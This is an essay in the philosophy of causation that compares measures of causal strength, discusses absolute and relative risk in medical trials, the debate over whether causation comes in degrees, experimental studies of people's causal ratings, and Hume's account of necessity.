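Rain in New York makes people buy umbrellas, but it has no influence on whether Barcelona win their next Champions League match. Sprenger thinks rain must therefore cause the combination of umbrella sales and a Barcelona win less strongly than it causes umbrella sales alone. Suppose rain raises the chance of high umbrella sales from 0.2 to 0.8, and Barcelona have an even chance of winning. Rain then raises the chance of both from 0.1 to 0.4. The difference between the probabilities with and without rain is 0.6 for umbrella sales alone and 0.3 for the combination, while their ratio is 4 in both cases.

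He proves that, among measures that compare a cause with its absence, only the ratio x / y and its rescalings stay the same when an irrelevant effect is added, because the addition multiplies x and y by the same number. He considers this close to a refutation of the ratio. In his medical example, a painkiller has the same ratio for relieving headaches as for relieving headaches and lowering cholesterol together, which might mislead doctors into prescribing it for cholesterol.

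That danger seems remote, since a trial that reported cholesterol separately would show a ratio of 1. Sometimes we also want a measure that ignores an irrelevant factor. Suppose a yellow fever vaccine cuts an exposed traveller's chance of infection from 0.5 to 0.05. Where one traveller in five meets an infected mosquito, the vaccine lowers the risk from 0.1 to 0.01. Where one in a hundred does, it lowers the risk from 0.005 to 0.0005. The difference falls from 0.09 to 0.0045, but the ratio stays at 0.1. Infection requires both exposure and a failure of protection, and the vaccine affects only the second, so exposure is irrelevant in the same way as the football match. The difference is more useful to a traveller deciding whether to get vaccinated, but the ratio describes the vaccine better, and a doctor in one region could use the ratio from a trial in another.

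The same reasoning supports causal power for causes that bring an effect about. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) models treatments as working through biological "switches" that turn their effect on or off in each person. Under certain assumptions about the switches, the risk ratio stays stable between settings when a treatment lowers a risk, and the survival ratio, (1 − x) / (1 − y), stays stable when a treatment raises one. The survival ratio is 1 minus causal power. Sprenger's theorems lead to the same pair of measures. If irrelevant effects leave a cause's strength undiluted only when the cause is preventive, and a cause that promotes an effect more strongly also prevents its absence more strongly, the measure must rank promoting causes by causal power and preventive causes by relative reduction in risk.

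The choice of measure matters when we use the first chemical's effect in one strain of mice to predict its effect in others. Suppose 10 per cent of the mice in another strain have the gene on without the injection. If the survival ratio stays at 0.8, the rate with the injection will be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28. If the difference stays the same instead, the rate will be 0.2, and if the ratio stays the same, it will be 0.12. In a strain where 95 per cent have the gene on without the injection, a constant survival ratio gives a rate of 0.96, but a constant difference gives 1.05 and a constant ratio gives 1.14, which are not possible probabilities.

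*Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) reports that entomologists, toxicologists, psychologists, philosophers, computer scientists and epidemiologists have arrived at Sheps's idea independently. That is some evidence that it answers a question many people have, though *Shall we count the living or the dead?* concedes that the switch model will rarely describe reality perfectly. An advantage of the difference in risk is that its value for a population is the average of its values in the groups, weighted by group size. If a drug raises a risk from 0.02 to 0.04 in men and leaves it at 0.20 in women, then in a population that is half men the risk goes from 0.11 to 0.12. The difference of 0.01 is the average of 0.02 and 0, but the ratio is 1.09, well below 1.5, the average of 2 and 1.

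### Absolute and relative risk in medicine

Medical researchers call the difference the absolute risk reduction. They also use the relative risk reduction, the proportion of the original risk that a treatment removes. In the Heart Protection Study, which gave more than 20,000 people at risk of heart disease either simvastatin or a placebo for five years, 12.9 per cent of the simvastatin group died and 14.7 per cent of the placebo group. The absolute reduction was 1.8 percentage points and the relative reduction 12.2 per cent. Sprenger and Stegenga (2017), in *Three Arguments for Absolute Outcome Measures*, note that the study's abstract gave both death rates but reported only the relative reduction as a measure of effect. They cite a survey in which 75 per cent of articles in medical and epidemiological journals did the same.

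Relative figures can mislead. In the Helsinki Heart Study, the drug gemfibrozil lowered the five-year rate of cardiac disease from 4.1 to 2.7 per cent, a relative reduction of 34 per cent and an absolute reduction of 1.4 percentage points. When researchers presented these two figures to physicians as results for two different drugs, the physicians were much more likely to prescribe the one with the 34 per cent reduction. This may not have been a mistake in reasoning, since they did not know the original risk. But in another experiment, people were told that a patient had a 50 per cent chance of dying within a year and that a medicine would halve it. When asked how many deaths the medicine would prevent among 100 people, 28.2 per cent correctly answered 25 and 47.7 per cent answered 50.

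Sprenger and Stegenga also prove that the difference is enough for choosing between treatments. Let u be how much better it is to recover than not to, and let c be the extra cost of the treatment, including its side effects, on the same scale. Treatment is worth having if

x − y > c / u

We can't tell from the ratio alone whether a patient should take the tablets, because the answer also depends on the patient's original risk. Suppose a heart attack is 50 times as bad as taking the tablets, so that they are worth taking only if they lower the risk by more than 2 percentage points. A drug that removes 34 per cent of the risk lowers a 4.1 per cent risk by 1.4 points, which is too little, but lowers a 12 per cent risk by about 4 points, which is enough.

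The example also shows that the relative figure can help estimate a patient's own absolute reduction. A doctor who applied the Helsinki study's 1.4-point reduction to the second patient would wrongly refuse her the drug. If the relative effect is stable, it would be better to apply the 34 per cent to her own risk. The proof shows that a patient's own absolute reduction is all she needs to know, but that reduction may differ from the trial's.

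Hoefer and Krauss, in *Measures of effectiveness in medical research*, defend reporting both relative and absolute measures. Stegenga, in *Red herrings about relative measures*, replied that they had neglected all his fundamental arguments. *How to measure effect sizes for rational decision making* takes a position between them, arguing that relative measures are sometimes just as good for making a decision but never supply relevant information that absolute measures could not. This may be true of an ideal report that gives the absolute reduction for every level of risk. Few trials do that, so the practical case for reporting both measures, along with the original risk, looks strong.

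### One default measure or several?

Sprenger (2016) argued in *Foundations for a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* that no single measure could satisfy all the natural constraints. The final version is more optimistic and treats the difference measure as the default, with any other choice needing special justification. But it makes this claim only for strength understood as the difference an intervention would make, and one of its cases seems to call for a different measure.

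An assassin poisons the king's wine, and a reliable backup assassin will shoot the king if he does not drink it. The king drinks and dies. The probability of death given the poison is close to 1, so the poison is a strong cause on Pearl and Halpern's measure. But the difference between that probability and the probability of death if he had not drunk the poison is close to 0, because the backup would have shot him.

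Sprenger thinks every measure that compares the cause with its absence will agree with the difference here, but causal power can disagree. Suppose the poison kills 99 times in 100 and the backup 95 times. The difference is 0.04, while causal power is 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.8. That figure is fragile, since it would fall to zero if the poison were only as reliable as the backup. It is also hard to interpret, because causal power assumes that causes act independently, and this backup acts only if nobody drinks the poison.

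Sprenger calls the condition that singles out the bare probability "conditional equivalence". It says that if two effects are equivalent once the cause has happened, the cause is equally strong for both. Given that the king drinks the poison, "the king dies" and "the king drinks poison and dies" are equivalent. Without the poison, the first is very likely and the second is impossible. A measure that assigns the poison the same strength for both effects therefore cannot depend on what would have happened without it.

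He answers the poisoner example by saying that a cause's strength depends on context. An umbrella is enough to keep someone dry, but we would hesitate to call it a strong cause of staying dry in a desert. A yellow fever vaccination makes a great difference to people who will be exposed to the virus and almost none to others. This answer works well for the vaccine, because a traveller can find out which context she is in. It works less well for the king, whose context includes the backup. Someone who still calls the poison a strong cause of his death probably means that it contributed a lot to that one event, which is a separate matter from how much difference poisoning makes.

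The choice of measure can also depend on how we want to combine several effects. If a drug causes diarrhoea and a sore throat, independently and equally strongly, we might want to say that it causes the pair with the same strength. Sprenger shows that this requirement leads to a measure based on log y / log x, where x and y are the effect's probabilities with and without the cause. (The published formula inverts this fraction, which would give stronger causes lower scores.) If the drug raises the probability of each side effect from 0.1 to 0.4, it raises the probability of both together from 0.01 to 0.16. The measure is about 2.5 in either case, while the difference in probabilities drops from 0.3 to 0.15. Sprenger allows that such a measure may be reasonable for averaging over many effects.

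Comolatti and Hoel think nobody needs to agree on one measure, since over a dozen measures are built from the same few ingredients and behave similarly under many conditions. But measures with the same ingredients can give different results, as the two chemicals show. A scientist who has to pick one of the chemicals still needs a reason for choosing a formula.

Newer measures mostly concern explanation, where closeness to the effect can matter as well as probability. Eva and Stern (2019), in *Causal Explanatory Power*, tell of a girl who asks her father why their football team lost. He replies that they were losing by fifty points when the last quarter began. The answer makes the defeat very predictable and explains almost nothing, and she is satisfied only when she hears that the best player got injured in the opening minutes. Kinney (2023), in *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and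 Explanatory Power*, builds this into a formula:

(x − b) / (x + b + απ)

Here π is how close the cause is to the effect in the causal graph, from 0 to 1, and α is a positive constant that sets how much closeness counts against an explanation. In a graph with only the injection and the gene, π is 0 by Kinney's definition, and the two chemicals score 0.043 and 0.026. This ranking agrees with the ratio's and disagrees with those given by the difference and causal power.

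Sprenger's case for the difference measure is strongest for decisions and chains of causes. It is weaker for predicting what a cause will do in other settings, where causal power or the ratio may be more stable, and it has little bearing on explanation or single events. Calling the difference the "default" is fair if that means the measure to report when no purpose has been specified.

### What a strength is relative to

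Whichever formula we choose, its value describes a population. Combat raises the probability of post-traumatic stress disorder much more in some soldiers than in others, depending on their earlier trauma, their unit and their relationships after they return, and it could even lower the probability in some. Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, recalls that John Dupré was content with the average effect in such cases, while Eells called it "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". An army planning care for its veterans can use the average, though it may be badly wrong about a particular soldier.

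The measured strength of a cause also depends on what it is compared with. Simvastatin reduced the death rate by 1.8 percentage points compared with a placebo. If an older drug had brought the rate down to 13.2 per cent, simvastatin's reduction compared with that drug would be 0.3 points.

It also depends on the causal graph, because x and y are the probabilities that would hold if someone intervened. In the coffee survey, the difference is 0.4 if coffee disturbs sleep and nothing confounds the two, and 0 if a stressful job explains the whole pattern.

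Finally, none of the formulas depends on the number of mice, but causal support does, and it clearly distinguishes the two chemicals. With uniform priors on the unknown strengths, the second experiment gives a Bayes factor of about 24 in favour of a link, while the first gives about 0.7, which is slight evidence against one.

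## Can one cause of an event be more of a cause than another?

On the difference measure, the poison hardly caused the king's death, since the second assassin would have shot him anyway, but the poison is what killed him. To say how much it contributed, we need a measure for that one death, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that smoking could be a stronger cause of heart disease in the UK than obesity, but they deny that one particular event can be more of a cause of an outcome than another.

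In the standard example, two firms pollute a river, one releasing 80 per cent of the waste and the other 20 per cent, and people downstream fall ill as a result. Illari and colleagues point out that even those who deny that causation comes in degrees agree that the first firm looks like the bigger cause, and dispute only whether it is.

### Ways of ranking the causes

David Lewis's "Causation as influence" (2000) makes degrees part of the theory of causation. One event influences another if small changes in when or how the first happened would have changed when or how the second did. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. A heavier stone from Suzy would have broken the bottle differently, while a heavier stone from Billy would have made almost no difference. Because influence comes in degrees, causation does too. The account also gives a sensible answer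 about the king, since a faster poison would have killed him sooner and a better gun in the backup's hands would have changed nothing.

Lewis's theory may still rank causes wrongly. In *Strevens’s Counterexample to Lewis’s “Causation as Influence”, and Degrees of Causation*, Goh (2020) discusses a case in which Sylvie and Bruno each fire a ball at a jar. Goh argues that the theory does not match our intuitions about which of them was more of a cause of the jar's breaking.

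Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004) proposed a measure that is easier to calculate, which they called the degree of responsibility. Let N be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause in question. The degree of responsibility is then

1 / (N + 1)

If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made the difference. Five voters would have to switch sides, making it 6 to 5, before any one remaining supporter's vote decided the election. N, the number of votes that must change, is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), or 1/6. If the actual vote was 6 to 5, N is 0 and each of the six supporters has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

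The measure gives some unexpected results in the river case. Suppose firm X dumps 80 tonnes and firm Y dumps 20, and the fish die if the total reaches a certain threshold.

| Fish die at | X (80 tonnes) | Y (20 tonnes) | Responsibility of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | necessary, not sufficient | necessary, not sufficient | 1 and 1 |
| 50 tonnes | necessary and sufficient | neither | 1 and 0 |
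| 15 tonnes | sufficient, not necessary | sufficient, not necessary | 1/2 and 1/2 |

X scores higher than Y only in the middle case, and there Y did not contribute to the deaths at all. The intuition that X is four times as much of a cause does not come from this measure, but probably from thinking about the amount of pollution, which X and Y produced in a ratio of 4 to 1.

Other proposals rank causes by how close in time they were to the effect, how much energy or other conserved quantity they transferred to it, or how strong their power to produce it was. Demirtas complains that writers who defend or attack degrees of causation often don't make clear what they mean by the term. According to Illari and colleagues, he distinguishes a relative sense, in which one cause is more significant than another, from a more absolute sense and from causal strength.

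The main argument for degrees of causation is that people already rely on them. We ask which policy contributed most to the Covid-19 death toll, and courts make one careless driver pay more than another. The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks that, if causation is graded, the law need only decide where on the scale liability begins.

### Two assassins

Sartorio's objection starts from two natural ways to measure a cause's contribution, by how close it comes to being necessary for the effect or by how close it comes to being sufficient for it. She compares two shootings. In one, two assassins fire at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. In the other, the victim dies only because both bullets hit. Each shot was sufficient but not necessary in the first case, and necessary but not sufficient in the second. The two measures therefore give opposite answers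 about which assassins contributed more.

Sartorio makes the same point with a bean dish. The cook uses black beans because they are the first she finds in the pantry, though any beans would do, and adds cilantro because no other herb gives the right taste. The dish contains more beans than cilantro, but only the cilantro is irreplaceable. Sartorio finds no principled way to say which contributed more overall, and concludes that the question makes no sense. On her view, a cause is something that joins with other causes to bring about an effect, and a thing either does that or does not. She thinks causation only appears to come in degrees, and that philosophers can explain away this illusion differently in different kinds of case.

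The conflict is less serious if we know what the measure is for. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024) want one that helps assign moral responsibility, and they argue that sufficiency is the better criterion for this purpose. Suppose ten units of a chemical will kill a species of fish, and one company dumps nine units and another dumps one. Both companies' dumping was necessary, so the necessity criterion treats them alike, although the first company seems far more responsible. The necessity criterion would also imply that people can reduce their responsibility by recruiting accomplices. If two companies each dump ten units, neither's dumping is necessary, and if a third does the same, each contribution is even further from being necessary, but it is hard to believe that this makes the first two companies less responsible.

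They conclude that each assassin whose bullet was enough to kill contributed more than each assassin whose bullet was not. They think many people are also drawn to the opposite answer because each assassin in the second case could have saved the victim by not shooting. Failing to prevent a death one could have prevented is a further reason for blame, but it has nothing to do with degrees of contribution.

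This is a reasonable answer about responsibility. But it doesn't rank the beans and the cilantro, because ingredients aren't responsible for anything, and someone deciding which one to buy more carefully would do better to think about necessity. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs's treatment of voting is less convincing. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each voter less responsibility in an 11 to 0 vote than in a close one, as the necessity criterion suggests. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs reply that we excuse people for doing what everybody does. This might explain the polluter case, but it doesn't apply to voters, because casting a vote needs no excuse.

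### Do other quantities do all the work?

Baron and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to blame or punish people to different degrees, but deny that this requires degrees of causation. In one of Sartorio's cases, three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of X's reaches the water, all of Y's evaporates, and one drop of Z's gets in. X seems more to blame than Z. We could explain this by saying that X was more of a cause of the pollution, but we can equally say that X caused more pollution, which requires only the amount of pollution to come in degrees.

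The same replacement works for money. If one director loses a company a million dollars and another loses it a hundred thousand, the first caused more of the loss. Nobody can cause more of a death than somebody else, so for deaths Baron and colleagues use other quantities, such as how hard each attacker hit, how much of the planning each did, or how likely each made the death. Negligence can also matter separately from loss. If the director who lost less had taken out unauthorised loans, while the other had been careless only in ways common among directors, we might hold the one who took out the loans more liable for being more negligent.

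They then argue more generally that anyone who says that X was more of a cause than Y must be able to say what makes this true, for example that X was closer to being sufficient. But that fact can explain the difference in blame directly, so we don't need degrees of causation to explain it.

Baron and colleagues recognise that this argument would prove too much on its own. If causation consists in counterfactual dependence (the effect would not have happened without the cause), we could also drop causation and speak only of dependence. So they need to find some further fault with degrees of causation to show that we should drop them.

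Some philosophers use the writing of their own paper to show that causes can contribute in different ways. Suppose that author A had the guiding idea but did very little work, B put in the most hours on references and tidying up, and C wrote most of the words. A was closest to being necessary, and B was perhaps closest to being sufficient. Each fact matters for something, such as how grateful the others should be or who should do the revisions. Calling one of them the degree of causation would wrongly suggest that it matters most. If someone asks what A contributed more of, "more causing" doesn't answer the question.

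One might try to combine the rankings instead. Suppose the authors rank as follows:

| Contribution | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | A | B | C |
| Hours | B | C | A |
| Words | C | A | B |

If the majority of these rankings decides, A beats B on ideas and words, B beats C on ideas and hours, and C beats A on hours and words. So A contributed more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, which is not a consistent order. Arrow's impossibility theorem, from the theory of voting, shows that no method of combining rankings can handle every possible set of rankings, respect unanimity, compare two candidates without regard to a third, avoid letting one ranking always decide, and always produce a consistent order. Baron and colleagues conclude that there is no overall degree of causation to determine how much responsibility each cause of an event bears.

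But Arrow's theorem is about combining orders, and we often know amounts as well. The difference measure from the last section is the sufficiency of a cause plus its necessity, minus 1. Because it adds the scores themselves, it can order every pair of causes and still meet the conditions that Baron and colleagues list. If each shot by Sartorio's assassins scores 1 for each criterion it meets and 0 for each it fails, both shots total 1, so they tie. Aggregation is therefore possible, but we lack a reason for giving necessity and sufficiency equal weight, and it is even less clear how many hours of checking references are worth one good idea. These arbitrary weights are the weakness of an overall degree of causation, and the theorem adds little to that objection.

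### Do degrees need a single measure?

Defenders of degrees have replied that a scale can be useful even if it does not settle every comparison. In *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* (2023), Goh gives the example of Clement, who gets drunk on moonshine and light beer. It is natural to say that the moonshine was more of a cause of his drunkenness. Illari and colleagues describe Goh as defending an "incommensurable" approach, in which the different standards need not reduce to one. In Clement's case, the moonshine ranks higher by both necessity and sufficiency, at least if the moonshine alone would have made him drunk and the beer alone would not. Someone could therefore rank the moonshine above the beer and decline to rank the cilantro against the beans.

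Illari and colleagues go further, arguing that disagreement about the measure does no harm in science. Nutrition researchers have several ways of scoring how healthy a diet is and dispute what counts as ultra-processed food, but they agree that a poor diet causes many chronic diseases. Scientists also need some way to choose among causes. The Foresight map of obesity, which the British government published in 2007, contains 108 factors and about 300 causal links, and listing them all would explain very little about why obesity rose in a particular town.

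One example is a person with diabetes whose blood glucose was too low at ten on Tuesday morning. The previous day's exercise, that morning's insulin and her breakfast all contributed, and she wants to know which to change. Merck and Kleinberg developed a method in 2016 that estimates how much each one affected the probability, timing and severity of the episode, so she can look at whichever of these she cares about. However, too much causal information can make people choose worse. In a study by Kleinberg and Marsh covering 16 kinds of decision, people who saw only the information relevant to the decision chose better than people who saw a complex causal model, and those with the most complex models did no better than people with no information.

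This defence is convincing about the usefulness of the quantities, but Baron and colleagues never doubted that. When we call one cause "more of a cause" than another, "more" can refer to its effect on the probability, timing or severity of the event. Someone who prefers Baron and colleagues' way of speaking can say that the insulin affected the probability more and the breakfast affected the severity more, without leaving anything out.

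The remaining disagreement is about what it would take for causation to have degrees. Baron and colleagues require a single complete ranking of causes, because they expect degrees of causation to determine who deserves the greater punishment. Illari and colleagues agree that degrees of causation cannot do that, so they do not require such a ranking. Baron and colleagues themselves compare "more of a cause" with "healthier", which also covers many things, from blood pressure to lung function. Doctors cannot always say which of two patients is healthier, yet few people would conclude that health does not come in degrees. If causation is like health in this respect, Sartorio's puzzle shows that some causes cannot be compared, not that all causes are equal.

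### What does a rating of 50 mean?

One argument that causation comes in degrees is that people seem to judge it that way. When psychologists ask how much one event caused another, many people choose a number between the extremes. Baron and colleagues suspect that these people are reporting how sure they are that the first event was a cause at all, and cite O'Neill and colleagues' *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* as evidence.

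O'Neill and colleagues first reanalysed data from four earlier studies to see how the answers were distributed. An early poster on this work, *Are causal judgments graded?*, gives the details. One study used video clips and a sliding scale, and the other three used short stories and scales of seven or nine points. In all four, the ratings formed three clusters, for "not a cause", "a cause" and something in between. They checked for more than one peak with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of numbers departs from the nearest distribution with a single peak. The departures ranged from 0.077 to 0.111, all far too large to be due to chance. Rounding each rating to one of three values still captured between 92 and 95 per cent of the variation.

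These figures are slightly weaker evidence than they appear. Ratings spread evenly along a slider would also keep 84 to 89 per cent of their variation when rounded to three values, depending on where the cuts fall. The dip test is designed for continuous scales. Answers on a seven-point scale can fall only on seven numbers, so the test can wrongly indicate several peaks even if most people chose the middle. The sliding scale does not have this problem, and its dip of 0.104 is the best evidence of the four.

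The clusters affect how we should read averages. If 40 of 100 people rate an event at 100 and the other 60 rate it at 0, the average is 40. If a change in the story moves 20 more people to 100, the average rises to 60, but nobody has given a rating in between. According to the poster, the smooth effects in earlier research were trends across groups, and individuals mostly move from one category to another. Much of the evidence that people judge causes in degrees consists of averages like these.

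Experiment 1 in the published paper tested whether the remaining ratings, those in the middle, express doubt. Confident people tended to say that something was or was not a cause, and unsure people tended to give a rating in between. Baron and colleagues rely on this result. But the poster also describes a replication of the video study in which some people gave middling ratings with high confidence, and doubt cannot explain those.

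Experiment 2 tested whether people also use middling ratings to express a belief about causal strength. It varied the number of businesses dumping waste, whether one business was enough to contaminate the area or several were needed, and how normal the causes were. Confidence again accounted for some of the variation in ratings, but it did not explain away any of the three effects. Adding businesses made each one seem less of a cause without making participants less confident. Baron and colleagues do not discuss this experiment, which contradicts the idea that a rating of 50 is only a credence of 0.5. Illari and colleagues seem right that the paper counts against the view Baron and colleagues cite it for.

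Other studies have found results consistent with Experiment 2. In one by Barbara Spellman (1997), people knew all the relevant probabilities, which events had occurred and the outcome, so they had nothing left to be unsure about. They still rated an event as more of a cause the more it had raised the probability of the outcome. In studies of team contests where one high score was enough to win, people gave each of three high scorers less credit than they gave a lone high scorer. Illari and colleagues report that Chockler and Halpern's idea of closeness to being decisive predicts such ratings well. People do, then, judge that each cause contributes less as more are added, even if Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs think they should not.

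### Why an unlikely cause seems stronger

Suppose a player wins a prize only if she rolls a six and tosses heads, and she does both. People say the six caused the win more than the heads did, although she needed both equally. If either result is enough to win and she again gets both, people give the higher rating to the heads, the more probable result. Illari and colleagues describe this reversal as well established across many studies and rating scales.

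A model that Icard, Kominsky and Knobe published in 2017 reproduces this pattern. They suppose that people imagine many versions of the event, in which the candidate cause happens about as often as it normally would. In versions without the cause, people check whether the effect would not have occurred, with everything else as it actually was. In versions with the cause, they check whether the effect would have occurred even if the other causes had varied as usual. The strength of the cause is the proportion of versions that pass their check.

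In the game that requires both a six and heads, the player loses in every version without a six, so these versions, five sixths of the total, all pass the check. In the remaining sixth she rolls a six and wins half the time, so the six scores 5/6 + 1/12, or about 0.92. For the heads, the half of the versions with tails all pass, and the other half pass only when she rolls a six, which gives 1/2 + 1/12, or about 0.58. If either a six or heads is enough, the versions without a six all fail, because the heads would have won the prize anyway, and the versions with a six all pass. The six now scores 1/6 and the heads 1/2.

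In this model, people use both of Sartorio's criteria. They judge a rare cause mostly by whether it was necessary and a common one mostly by whether it was sufficient. If each assassin shoots with probability p, a shot that was sufficient but not necessary scores p, and a shot that was necessary but not sufficient scores 1 − p + p². The second score is larger by (1 − p)² for any p below 1. At p = 0.1, the scores are 0.1 and 0.91. If ordinary judgement works this way, people count each assassin as more of a cause when both bullets were needed, which is the opposite of Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs's answer.

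How much people credit one cause also depends on how probable the other causes are. A match normally gets the credit for starting a fire because oxygen is almost always present. If the match starts a fire in a vacuum chamber that should have contained no oxygen, people blame the match less. In the model, this happens because most of the imagined versions in which the match is struck have no oxygen, and therefore no fire.

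People may prefer unusual causes partly because of what they think the person acting could foresee, at least when the causes are actions. Kirfel and Lagnado (2021) argued that someone who does something unusual while everyone else behaves predictably can better foresee what will happen. In their experiments, people did not judge an unusual action to be more of a cause if the person doing it had no such advantage. Foresight can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also occurs with dice. Henne and colleagues also found that people still preferred unusual causes when watching videos that gave little sign of anyone acting on purpose.

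The same kind of model may explain why confidence and ratings go together. In *Modeling confidence in causal judgments*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2024) asked 3,020 people to judge causes and say how confident they were. Confidence depended on how normal the causes were. A model predicted this pattern on the assumption that people are more confident when the effect of the cause varies less across the possibilities they imagine. O'Neill reports in *Causal Judgment* that many versions of the model failed to predict people's confidence and one succeeded.

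This suggests another reading of Experiment 1. In a model like Icard's, each imagined version either passes or fails, so the results vary most when half pass. If s is the score, the standard deviation is √(s(1 − s)), which is 0.5 when s is 0.5 and about 0.28 when s is 0.92. People would then have low confidence in middling strengths even if everyone who answered 50 was judging strength. The variation among imagined possibilities would be a confounder, so ratings and confidence would correlate even if neither measured the other.

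### From judgements to causation

Psychologists can settle how people use the phrase "more of a cause", and their results so far make the confidence explanation look incomplete. But Shou and Smithson (2015) found that the average answer and the level of agreement both changed substantially with the wording, depending on whether the question was about the existence of a link, its strength or what would happen next. The ratings also don't behave like shares of a total. According to *Plural Causes*, people's ratings of two causes taken together depend on how probable each was, but can't be worked out from their ratings of each cause alone.

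None of this shows whether causation itself has degrees. Baron and colleagues state the missing premise, that if something seems graded to people, it is graded. Sartorio rejects that premise when she compares degrees of causation to an optical illusion. An illusion that affected people consistently would produce consistent ratings even if causation had no degrees.

The dice game gives some reason for caution about treating such ratings as degrees of causation. Suppose two players each need a six and heads to win, and both get them, but the first has a fair coin and the second has a coin that lands heads only one time in six. In Icard's model, the six is a slightly weaker cause of the second player's win, at 0.86 instead of 0.92, even though the die rolled in the same way and the rules were the same. If causation is a matter of what passes between two events, such as energy or momentum, the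 difference in ratings must reflect something else. If causation is a matter of what would have happened in other circumstances, the ratings can be accepted, because the coin's bias is a fact about those circumstances. People's ratings fit the second view better, but they would look the same if the first view were true and people cared about other possibilities for practical reasons.

The ratings at the ends of the scale are just as hard to take at face value. According to *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, people are reluctant to call the oxygen, the lack of rain or the arsonist's birth a cause of a forest fire, even though the fire could not have happened without them. If most ratings were categorical because causation is all-or-nothing, the oxygen should get the same rating as the match. Philosophers who think that causation has no degrees usually count both as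 causes, so they need some other explanation for ratings of zero as well as for ratings around fifty.

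## Does Hume's account of causation leave room for degrees?

People's ratings of causes can match something outside the raters only if causation itself can come in degrees. Whether it can depends on what causation is, and the Scottish philosopher David Hume gave one of the most influential answers in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argued that when we watch one billiard ball strike another, we see the first arrive and the second move off, but nothing that compels the second to move. We call the first event a cause only because we have often seen events like it come just before events like the second. On this account, our belief in a cause can grow stronger, but Hume did not think that causation itself came in degrees.

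### Belief that grows with each instance

Hume's *Of the probability of causes*, a section of the *Treatise*, describes how the belief builds up. The first time we see one thing follow another, the experience has "little or no force". Each repetition adds to it until we reach "full assurance". Hume called this last stage proof and the earlier stages probability. He thought the change "from probabilities to proofs" was often "insensible", so we can tell a weak belief from a full one without being able to say which instance turned one into the other.

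Adults seldom go through these steps because they already know a lot about how causes behave. They can draw a conclusion from one experiment if they have prepared it carefully.

Most adult uncertainty comes from mixed experience. Hume imagines having found, by long observation, that only nineteen of every twenty ships return from sea. When twenty ships leave port, he pictures nineteen of them returning and one sinking. When he thinks about one particular ship, the nineteen pictures of a safe return merge into a single idea, which is more vivid than the picture of a wreck. Mattey calculates in *Notes on Hume's Treatise* that the idea of the ship's return is nineteen times as vivid as the idea of its loss. For Hume, one belief is stronger than another because it is more vivid.

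### Necessity that does not

Hume thought the causes themselves were reliable. A peasant whose clock has stopped can say only that it does not usually go right. A clockmaker knows that the spring always pushes the wheels with the same force, and looks for whatever got in the way, perhaps a grain of dust. After many such cases, philosophers conclude that the connection between all causes and effects is, in Hume's words, "equally necessary", and that apparent exceptions come from hidden causes working in the opposite direction. On this view, something also determined what happened to the twentieth ship, though nobody in port knew what it was.

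Hume's *Of the idea of necessary connexion* explains where the idea of necessity comes from. He held that every idea copies some earlier sensation or feeling, and no single collision of billiard balls supplies a feeling of necessity. A thousand collisions change nothing in the balls, since today's collision has no influence on last year's. But they do change the observer, whose mind starts to pass from the first event to the second by habit. That habit is the source of the idea, and Hume accordingly gives two definitions of a cause:

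- an object that comes just before another and next to it, where all objects like the first stand in the same relation to objects like the second
- an object that comes just before another and next to it, and whose idea leads the mind to form the idea of the other

Hume then argues that because objects either go together or do not, and the mind either passes from one to the other or does not, it is "impossible to admit of any medium betwixt chance and an absolute necessity".

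Hume's next sentence complicates this. He adds that weakening the conjunction or the habit does not change the nature of the necessity, because even among physical bodies these have "different degrees of constancy and force". He was arguing that human actions have causes in the same sense as collisions do, but his remark means that both ingredients of causation come in degrees, even though he denies that the relation does. The first definition can accommodate this, because broad kinds of event, such as winding a clock and the clock's going, are only usually found together, while a complete cause and its effect always are. The second definition is harder to reconcile with his denial. If a cause is whatever sets off the habit, and some habits are stronger than others, then some things might be causes to a greater degree than others.

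Millican argues in *Hume on Modality* that the first definition takes priority. Hume tells us to correct habits that do not match real uniformities, and his rules for judging causes elaborate the first definition. In the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he dropped nearly all of the *Treatise*'s claims that necessity exists only in the mind. In a footnote that keeps one of these claims, he refers to what we could infer if we were "perfectly acquainted with every circumstance". Someone with that much knowledge would have no partial beliefs about causes, so even the second definition would not make causation a matter of degree.

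### Causes that sometimes fail

Later philosophers turned Hume's first definition into a theory. In the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), one event causes another if it happens nearby and earlier, and if events of its kind are always followed by events of the other kind. This fits some physical causes but fits smoking badly. A German man who keeps smoking has about a 14 per cent risk of lung cancer by the age of 75, so about 86 in 100 such men do not get it by then. If a cause must always be followed by its effect, smoking does not cause lung cancer even in the 14 who get it.

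The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives two possible reasons for such exceptions. The circumstances may differ from one smoker to the next, or the outcome may not be determined in advance.

Hume held that when a cause seems to fail, something hidden has interfered, as when a grain of dust stops a watch. John Stuart Mill extended this idea in 1843 by identifying the cause with everything that together guarantees the effect, including the absence of anything that would prevent it. Smoking would then be only part of a cause, along with other factors such as an inherited susceptibility. Suppose that smoking leads to cancer in exactly those men who have the right combination of other factors, that 14 men in 100 have it, and that nobody else gets the disease. The strength of smoking as a cause, 0.14, would then be the proportion of men with that combination.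 In a country where 28 in 100 had it, smoking would be twice as strong a cause, although in each man it would still either complete a sufficient cause or do nothing. Causal strength can therefore vary by degree even if Hume is right that causation does not.

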